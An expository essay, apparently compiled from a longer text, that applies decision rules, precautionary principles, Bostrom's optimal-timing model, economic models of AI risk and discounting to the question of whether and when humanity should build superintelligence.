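Minimax regret compares each option with what the group would have chosen if it had known the truth. The regret of an option in a given state is the best available payoff in that state minus the option's own payoff. The group picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

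min over *a* of [max over *s* of (best payoff in *s* − *u*(*a*, *s*))]

If superintelligence is safe, the regret of waiting is 100 − 80 = 20. If it is unsafe, the regret is 40 − 30 = 10. The largest regret of waiting is therefore 20.

| Rule | Build now | Wait and test | Never build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with *p* = 5% | 95 | 77.5 | 40 | Build now |
| Maxmin expected utility with *p* from 5% to 50% | 50 | 55 | 40 | Wait and test |
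| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | 40 | 20 | 60 | Wait and test |
| Maximin over outcomes | 0 | 30 | 40 | Never build |

Each rule has a weakness. Expected utility depends on a guess at *p* that may have no basis. Building now is best if *p* is below 40%, waiting is best between 40% and 80%, and never building is best above 80%, so a group that cannot tell whether *p* is 5% or 50% does not know whether to build now or wait. Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers draw firm conclusions from assumptions that lack credibility.

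Treating every possibility as equally likely, to avoid guessing, makes the decision depend on how the group divides the possibilities. If the only two are "safe" and "unsafe", *p* is 50% and the group waits. But if the group divides "unsafe" into five kinds of failure, *p* becomes five-sixths and the group never builds.

Maximin over outcomes ignores everything except the worst case. If safe superintelligence were worth a million instead of 100, the group would still refuse it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of climate economics, describes decisions based on the worst case as often too conservative. Maxmin expected utility is more moderate, but in this example its choice depends only on the top of the range. If the range stopped at 39%, the group would build now, and if it extended to 81%, the group would never build. If it ran from 0% to 100%, the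 rule would match maximin over outcomes.

Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as disasters, so it does not always favour delay. In climate policy it can favour faster action, as the title of *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) indicates. However, it breaks the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, because adding an option that the group doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds a reckless crash programme worth 140 if superintelligence is safe and −50 if it is unsafe. The largest regrets become 40 for building now, 60 for waiting, 100 for never building and 90 for the crash programme, so the group switches from waiting to building now.

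### Choosing a decision rule

People can agree on every payoff and on the range of probabilities and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because they use different decision rules. Experts cannot settle this disagreement with more facts, since the facts are not in dispute. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". The group therefore has to choose the decision rule as well.

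Suppose one-third of the voters use expected utility with *p* = 5%, one-third use maxmin expected utility, and one-third use maximin over outcomes. Waiting then beats both building now and never building by two to one. There is no cycle because the voters' preferences are single-peaked when the options are ordered from building now, to waiting, to never building.

The group could instead vote on the decision rule first. But anyone who has seen the payoffs knows which option each rule selects, so people would probably vote for whichever rule selects the option they already prefer on superintelligence. The group could avoid this by adopting a rule for all dangerous technologies before considering any of them. However, a rule that looks reasonable for one danger can be ruinous when applied to many. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability.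 If it applied maximin to each, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for very bad hazards that are 90% likely.

A voter's reason for focusing on the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who are pessimistic because they cannot assign sharp probabilities from people who think worse scenarios deserve more weight even when the probabilities are known. If research narrowed the range of probabilities to between 1% and 2%, the first reason would mostly disappear, but the second would remain.

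### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible. A government that preserves a wilderness can still develop it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. Preservation therefore has an *option value*, the value of being able to use later information. This argument applies even to someone who maximises expected utility and has no special fear of disaster.

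The table's payoffs for waiting assume that a test would reveal for certain whether superintelligence is safe. Without delay, the group would then get 100 by building if it is safe and 40 by refusing if it is not. Delay reduces these payoffs by 20 and 10, to 80 and 30. When *p* is 50%, a test without delay would raise the expected payoff from 50 to 70. This gain of 20 exceeds the average loss from delay, which is 15, so waiting is worthwhile. When *p* is 5%, the gain is only 2 and the average loss is 19.5, so waiting is not worthwhile.

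The case for waiting depends on what people would learn in the meantime, and a bad test can remove that case. If the test misses half of all unsafe systems, the average payoff of waiting when superintelligence is unsafe falls from 30 to 10. Waiting then does not maximise expected utility, whatever the probability that superintelligence is unsafe. Even a cautious group that used maxmin expected utility, with a range of 5% to 50% for that probability, would build now, because the lowest expected utility is 50 for building, 45 for waiting and 40 for never building.

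In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the main unknown is how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The economist Li Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay progress by no more than 12 months. The regulator must keep both promises at every level of research productivity it cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, this is possible only if the regulator can rule out productivity below 57% of the central estimate.

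If safety research is somewhat more productive, a company can keep both promises by devoting all its computing power to safety research first and then following the usual path of development. Gan calculates that, at the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures, including the 75%, depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research might be much less productive than this policy requires, no policy can guarantee both promises, and the regulator must decide whether to risk a catastrophe or a longer delay.

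Some dangers might become apparent only as people build and use more powerful systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which postpones benefits, from learning by doing, which risks an irreversible mistake. It proves that when a regulator does not know what a company knows or wants, the best worst-case guarantee comes from capping how fast the company may scale up a technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The theorem deals with uncertainty about the company, but it assumes the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is good. The group still needs a way to choose that probability.

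A group can preserve its options without slowing AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The proposed strategy does not restrict the pace of AI progress.

### Refusal can be irreversible too

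About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved some of them, waiting does those people irreversible harm. Nick Bostrom has modelled this tradeoff from the point of view of people alive today.

A temporary ban could also become permanent. Officials whose jobs depend on the ban may defend it, and researchers may leave the field. Under a law like the proposed data centre moratorium, the ban would stay in place if the legislature deadlocked. A ban that prevented learning by doing could keep scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

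Suppose we add this danger to the example as some chance that waiting turns into never building, with a payoff of 40 whether or not superintelligence is safe. With a range of 5% to 50%, maxmin expected utility still favours waiting if that chance is below one-third, but favours building now if it is above one-third. A very cautious person could therefore oppose a pause because she expected it to last forever.

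Still, a ban is easier to undo than extinction. So the strongest case for building soon is that the people who would die during a ban matter a great deal, or that the ban would be very hard to lift.

### The precautionary principle

Many people respond to unknown dangers by appealing to the precautionary principle. Its weak version holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle is already part of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Such a duty would mean states could not use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but they would still have to choose between strict rules, a pause and a ban.

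According to an article from the Cato Institute, the strong version also covers lesser harms and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this version forbids every option, including inaction. Building superintelligence could kill everyone. Banning it could condemn people to die of diseases that it would have cured, or lead a secret project to build it with worse safeguards. Waiting carries some of both risks. Nobody can prove any of these options harmless, so a group cannot use a principle that demands proof to choose between them.

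The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. He illustrated it with a choice between two gambles. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would choose the second. Gardiner's principle tells us to avoid the worst case when three conditions hold:

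- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care little about what we might gain by taking the risk.
- The risky option could have an unacceptable outcome.

He added that the threat must be realistic.

Superintelligence plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but the second is much more doubtful. Most Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey saw good reasons to build superhuman AI, such as ending disease. Sunstein similarly objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

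But the second condition depends on which options we compare. Refusing superintelligence forever gives up 60 points if it is safe, whereas waiting gives up only 20. Someone could accept the risk of extinction to gain 60 points but not to gain 20. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a delay better than a permanent ban, provided that the delay would end and testing would make building much safer.

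The requirement that threats be realistic is also harder to apply than it sounds. Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept this requirement. Without it, anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster. But a group has to decide which threats are realistic, and people who put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.01% may not count it as one. So even a principle designed to work without probabilities requires some judgement about probability. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

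Tokson thinks AI is a prime case for maximin and concludes that governments should regulate it now. Sunstein is more hesitant, and would use maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not mean giving up too much. He also points out that Gardiner and the philosopher Jon Elster applied such reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, examples that now look badly out of date.

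### Combining ranges of probabilities

*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) proves that aggregation can become harder when each person has a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Suppose that people and the group all use maxmin expected utility, that people's values are diverse enough, and that the group respects the Pareto principle. Then the group must copy one person's preferences unless everyone's range is a single probability. This is true even if everyone has the same range.

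As before, one group hopes superintelligence will lead to a world government, and an equally large group hopes it will disperse power. Each values its favourite outcome at 1 and the other at 0. Nobody has any idea which outcome is more likely, so everyone's probability for each outcome ranges from 0% to 100%. Judged by its worst case, building is worth 0 to each group. If the status quo is worth 0.2 to each, both groups prefer it to building.

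Now suppose that society gives the groups equal weight. A world government is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, and dispersed power is worth the reverse, so building is worth 0.5 on average whichever outcome occurs. The status quo is worth 0.2. A society that applied maxmin expected utility to these averages would therefore build against everyone's wishes. Both groups oppose building because each fears a different worst case, though the two cannot both happen.

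Gajdos and colleagues show that society can respect unanimity by adding up the groups' own evaluations instead. Building then scores 0 and the status quo scores 0.4, so society refuses to build, even though building produces more total welfare whichever outcome occurs.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by applying the Pareto principle only to unambiguous preferences. A person *unambiguously* prefers one option to another if it has a higher expected utility at every probability in her range. In the example, the expected utility of building could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for each group, so neither group unambiguously prefers the status quo, and the principle allows society to build.

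This principle also determines which probabilities society may use. Society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities must lie within the range of probabilities held by every person with any weight in that sum. Danan and colleagues give the example of two governments assessing the chance of severe global warming. If one government's range is 10% to 50% and the other's is 40% to 60%, society may use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

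If those ranges are for the chance that superintelligence is unsafe, they favour waiting. Waiting and building now have the same expected utility at exactly 40%, and waiting has the higher one from there up to 50%. The two governments can therefore choose to wait without agreeing on a number.

If the ranges do not overlap, society can satisfy this principle only by giving some people no weight. Danan and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker principle, which applies only when people value the possible outcomes in the same way. Society may then use any weighted average of the probabilities that people consider plausible. For the two governments, this allows any probability from 10% to 60%. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed a test that requires a change to be better at every plausible probability. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) identifies this test as a special case of the weighted-average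 approach.

With a range of 10% to 60%, waiting is better than never building at every probability, but the range doesn't settle whether to wait or build now. Danan and colleagues show that any consistent way of completing the ranking amounts to choosing how cautious to be, which the group must still agree on. Society waits if it considers only the worst probability and builds now if it considers only the best.

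Both principles can also give a few people a great deal of influence. When society may use only probabilities that everyone accepts, and one person insists on exactly 1%, society must use 1% or give her no weight. When society may use the whole range of opinion, extreme views widen it. Published estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. If society adopted that full range and used maxmin expected utility, building now would score 0.1, waiting about 30 and never building 40, so a single pessimist could determine the result.

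## What would people alive today choose for their own sake?

Someone who cares only about her own life could still want superintelligence, because without it she will almost certainly die within decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk such a person should accept and how long she should be willing to wait. He takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out people whose existence depends on what humanity chooses. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette.

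In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he called this view a possible component of a more complex ethical view.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

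(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom told a critic he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily". With 400 years the limit is still 90%. It drops a long way only if the gain is small, for example to 33% if superintelligence would add just 20 years.

Even a small chance of a very long life can raise life expectancy substantially. Suppose that people who survived the arrival of superintelligence had a 1% chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise lived the usual 40. Their life expectancy would be 53.6 years, and building superintelligence would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were below 25%. This may mean that the chance of a very long life is valuable, or that expected years are a poor guide to what people want.

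The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that superintelligence could leave many people in inescapable servitude. If such outcomes are likely enough, the acceptable risk is lower.

### How long to wait

Humanity could also build superintelligence later, when it is safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, so waiting brings little net benefit, and the best delay is eight months.

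In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 when it falls by a tenth each year). These values give a *p*\* of about 19%, so people who cared only about their life expectancy would launch a system with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

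If the risk starts at 50%, people alive today would wait 9.4 years before launching. They would wait less if safety research were much faster or much slower. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they would wait only 1.7 years. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that they should launch immediately.

Bostrom then adds three complications, which the table introduces one at a time. A discount rate of 3% a year gives less weight to distant years. Life after superintelligence might be twice as good as life now. And extra years might be worth less to someone who already has many. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The limits in the second column follow from the paper's formulas.

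| What people value | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

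Discounting future years at 3% a year more than halves the acceptable risk. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years of present life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18.

The last row uses estimates from health economics that doubling the amount of life makes it about 67% more valuable. Someone with those preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of her remaining life. Bostrom says few people would accept a 50% chance of death to double their remaining lifespan. Many would presumably refuse a 10% chance too, in which case even his more cautious model understates their caution.

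### Develop quickly, deploy slowly

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a deployable system, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the system already exists and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5% a year. That pause would cut the risk to about 26%.

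In another scenario, the system is five years away, and until then safety research removes only 5% of the risk each year. If developers could speed up, the best policy in the model would be to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and then deploy it, 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on that burst of safety progress and on developers being willing to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and the best pause in his model is often longer than a year. The rest of the pause would need an agreement between rivals or a government order. He warns that either could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative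 countries, or turn into a permanent ban. If a long enough pause is unlikely, there is less reason to hurry towards the capability.

No one knows the starting risk either. When Bostrom treats seven values between 1% and 99% as equally likely and adds periodic safety tests to the first scenario, the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%.

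Ordinary medicine could change the answer more. If it lowered death rates during the pause as much as superintelligence would, the best pause, starting from a 50% risk, would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom admits that such a breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably, but a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he never estimates how likely it is.

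### The old, the sick and the poor

People with little time left should be in more of a hurry. The table applies Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting, to people with different life expectancies, when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The formula unrealistically assumes that a person's yearly chance of dying never changes, so the numbers are only rough.

| Expected years left | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
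|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 44% | 1.3 years |
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 96% | 13% | 12.7 years |

All three would rather build today than never build, so they disagree only about when to build. Preferences over launch dates are single-peaked in this model, so a majority vote could settle the question without a cycle, and the median voter's preferred date wins.

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which he argues would bring the launch forward. The old and the sick may die before the odds improve, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

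This argument depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has less time left than a 20-year-old, but she has already had 60 more years of life. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe and deserve priority, and the best launch date is much later. He replies that illness and loneliness, rather than age itself, make late life less attractive. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 130.

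Faster safety research would narrow the conflict. If the risk halved every year, the person with 12 years left would wait 2.2 years and the person with 60 would wait 4.5, so their preferred launch dates would be about two years apart instead of eleven. The risk at launch would also be much lower, at about 11% for the first person and 2% for the second.

The poor have the most to gain from superintelligence, but only if they get a share of the benefits, and Bostrom leaves most questions of distribution aside. If superintelligence gave 3,000 billionaires an extra 1,400 years of life each and everyone else nothing, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

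Ownership could divide people in the same way. Suppose five households earn 10 each, and AI would double their total income from 50 to 100. If one household owned all the AI, it might earn 68 while the others' wages fell to 8 each. Four of the five would vote against AI, even though the total would be enough to make everyone better off. Selling them shares in advance could win them over, but a promise to compensate them later might not, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to break that promise.

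### Why older voters worry more

Older Americans generally report more concern about AI than younger ones. If people followed their self-interest as Bostrom describes it, the old would instead be the most eager to build superintelligence quickly.

This pattern does not directly contradict the model, because a person can worry about an operation and still want it soon. Worry about AI also covers much more than superintelligence. An older voter might be thinking of fraud, or of a world that is becoming hard to understand. Even so, it is surprising that the people with the most to gain worry more.

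Bostrom suggests several reasons why stated preferences might differ from self-interest. One is that age groups may disagree about the facts. Older people might think AI is more dangerous than younger people do, or doubt that it will bring rejuvenation in time to help them. Such doubts would be reasonable. If the treatments took 15 years to reach patients, a person with a life expectancy of 12 years would have about a 29% chance of living to receive them, compared with 78% for someone with 60 years left. A long enough delay between superintelligence and the treatments would remove much of older people's reason to hurry.

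Another possible reason is older people's concern for their grandchildren, who have more time to wait. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents. Mutual concern could bring the two groups' views closer, but it could reverse which group prefers to wait longer only if each cared more about the other's survival than about its own. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation.

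Some older people may also not want to live for centuries. Pollsters could test this by asking people of different ages what risk of death they would accept for a treatment certain to restore their youth. If the old accepted more risk than the young, their worry about AI would probably come from doubts about its benefits. If they accepted less, Bostrom would be wrong about what they want.

### Richer lives or longer ones

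Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the prize is mainly wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

Suppose that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that the planner can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that life at today's living standard is worth 6 units, and that another 10% of consumption adds about 0.1. Running AI for the first year is worthwhile because the gain of about 0.1 units exceeds the expected loss of 0.06, which is 1% of 6.

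If every further 10% of consumption also adds about 0.1 units, the planner stops when life is worth 10 units, because the expected loss then equals the gain. That takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen about 55-fold and there is a 33% chance that humanity has died out. But if each doubling of consumption adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. In that case the value of life can never exceed 7 units, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

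Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also makes people live longer, as Bostrom notes. A rich person may get little from another car but a great deal from another healthy decade. Bostrom and more cautious economists therefore disagree partly about whether superintelligence would greatly extend life or mostly make people richer.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare scenarios in which AI takes over economic decisions, ranging from abundance for everyone to human extinction. Assuming what they consider realistic risk aversion, they find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. The gain from abundance can outweigh the loss from extinction only if there is no limit to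 how good life can be at any one moment, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

Their planner also has a reason for caution that a self-interested individual lacks. An individual will die anyway, so she would lose at most the rest of her life to extinction. Humanity can continue as long as new generations replace old ones, and extinction would end that too.

Still, people who cared only about themselves would have good reason to pay for safety. In later work, Jones compares the risk from AI with what people already spend to avoid other dangers. US regulators value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, roughly US annual output per person. Jones concludes that heavy spending on AI safety can be justified without giving any weight to future generations.

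### Would people take the gamble?

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to surgery, but a surgical patient normally decides for herself, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that building should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that one can study how a choice affects people's interests without settling who should make it. That is fair, but it means that a gain in life expectancy cannot by itself justify imposing the risk, because it doesn't settle whether people have a right to refuse.

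Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* inferred that, under the basic model, it would also be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is right. If a lottery chose the survivors, each person's remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), yet almost everyone would find the plan monstrous.

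Bostrom replied that his model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead very unequal. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they draw on moral considerations that the model leaves out, and anyone who relies on them has to ask whether similar considerations count against the original gamble.

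Bostrom's model also assumes preferences that few people are likely to have. Haggstrom predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a life of 1,000 years, let alone 20% or 95%, though he offers no survey to support this. A defender of the model could reply that people haven't thought seriously about living that long, and might change their minds if it became a realistic prospect. But as Haggstrom points out, taking the gamble on their behalf because they *ought* to want it would be paternalistic.

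The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that caring about children favours a later launch and caring about parents an earlier one, and that a superintelligence could help people understand the world. He left the wish that humanity continue for a later analysis, which he has not yet written.

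Even if that wish were weak, it could change the best date a lot. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

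## How much should future generations count?

If humanity survives, future people could outnumber the living many times over. They can't vote, answer polls or sign statements, so consulting only the living about superintelligence could leave out most of the people the decision affects. Estimates of what future people would want don't fit easily into social choice theory, because it starts from a fixed list of individuals and this decision changes who will exist.

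Suppose humanity builds superintelligence, and 20 billion people later live in the resulting world and are glad to be alive. If humanity refuses, 20 billion different people live instead, and they are glad too. Each group owes its existence to the choice humanity made, so it has a strong reason to endorse that choice. Counting future people's votes would therefore only confirm whatever the living had decided.

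### Existing because of the choice

Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so a small change in when their parents met or conceived would have produced somebody else. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. Building superintelligence would disturb so many lives that, after a few generations, the people alive would probably all be different people from those who would have lived if humanity had refused to build it.

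Suppose humanity builds superintelligence carelessly, and the people of 2200 live under an oppressive machine government, though their lives are still worth living. If humanity had waited, the people of 2200 would have been free and much happier. Building carelessly seems to have wronged somebody, but it is hard to say whom. The oppressed people would not have existed if humanity had waited, and the free people never exist. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

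The problem arises for anyone who thinks that a bad act must be bad *for* someone. The person-affecting view leaves out people who would exist only if a given choice is made, so on that view the oppression of 2200 is no reason against careless building. Many philosophers found that unacceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it seemed obvious to many of them by the 1980s that a credible theory had to be impersonal, meaning that it also counts the good of those people. The best-known impersonal theory, total utilitarianism, prefers the outcome with the most total welfare.

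Adding up people's welfare also has a problem, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so by this measure the second population is better. This is normally a remote thought experiment, but someone might have to make the choice if a superintelligence could create people or digital minds in such numbers.

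Parfit later looked for a position in between. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he argued that existing can benefit a person, even though she would not have been worse off if she had never existed. On this view, the free people of 2200 would have received a larger benefit than the oppressed people did, which explains what was wrong with careless building. However, if existence is a benefit, creating more happy people confers more benefits, which may lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion.

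The two views differ most over extinction. Roughly eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, which is the whole loss on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes every life that would have followed.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how large that second loss could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster would then forfeit more than ten trillion lives. If the inhabitants were digital minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

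Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters more than building superintelligence quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

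The arithmetic is simple if a good future has a steady value for *T* years. Let *s* be the chance of reaching it. A delay of *d* years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

(*s* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *s* × *T*

so *d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*s* + 0.01). With a billion years and a chance of success of 80%, *d* is about 12 million years. People who care only about their own life expectancy would accept a much shorter delay for the same improvement. It is about six months in Bostrom's later model, which assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and between one and two years at the actual death rate of about 0.75%. Bostrom saw this difference in 2003. He wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

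The argument hardly depends on humans settling other stars. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only a million more years, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still be worth a delay of about 12,000 years. The argument depends more on the assumption that future lives would be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, arguing that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably make its members' lives worth living. But it might not do so, and if the future might contain more misery than happiness, preserving it is less valuable and could even be harmful.

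Many people will balk at the sacrifice this calculation would require of the living. With a billion years at stake, cutting the risk by one in a billion justifies waiting more than a year, during which about 60 million people die. And if all 10^23 potential inhabitants had standing, the eight billion people alive today would be less than a ten-trillionth of the electorate. Their preferences would matter only as evidence about what is good for everyone else. A defender can reply that the numbers are that large, and that ignoring them is the greater injustice. Bostrom adds that the conclusion holds even without pure utilitarianism, as long as one significant part of what matters adds up across people in this way.

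### What a discount rate does

A discount rate reduces the weight given to welfare in the far future. Welfare 200 years away keeps 82% of its weight at a rate of 0.1% a year, but only 5% at 1.5%. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change, which called for strong and immediate action. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) recounts William Nordhaus's objection that this conclusion does not hold at a market rate.

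The table applies four rates to superintelligence. It assumes a billion years of steady benefits after a successful launch and ignores everything before the launch. The third column shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk from 20% to 19%. The last column shows how long it is best to wait if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Discount rate | Weight of welfare 200 years away | Delay worth taking for a one-point cut | Best wait |
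|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 12 million years | 160 years |
| 0.1% | 82% | 12 years | 29 years |
| 1.5% | 5% | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 0.006% | 3 months | None |

Even a discount rate of 0.1% makes the longest delay worth accepting a million times shorter. The best delay varies much less with the discount rate. Someone who doesn't discount the future would launch superintelligence after 160 years, because by then the remaining risk is about one in 100 million and further waiting would remove almost no risk.

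Other dangers shorten the wait too. If dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics together had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, someone with no discount rate would also launch after 29 years. A constant yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate, which is one reason economists who think all generations matter equally still use a small positive rate. This justification is awkward for superintelligence, because the chance of extinction depends partly on what humanity decides.

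Economists also discount *money* because later generations will probably be richer and need it less. That is compatible with valuing everyone's welfare equally, and it supports much higher rates, but applying those rates to human survival produces strange results. Chichilnisky (1996) wrote in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* that at 5% a year, the Earth's entire output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, so preventing the planet's destruction then would justify spending no more than the price of an apartment. She overstated the effect, though the correct figure is still implausibly low. World output in the mid-1990s was about $30 trillion a year, which discounts to nearly $2 billion over 200 years and would take almost 400 years to fall to the price of an apartment.

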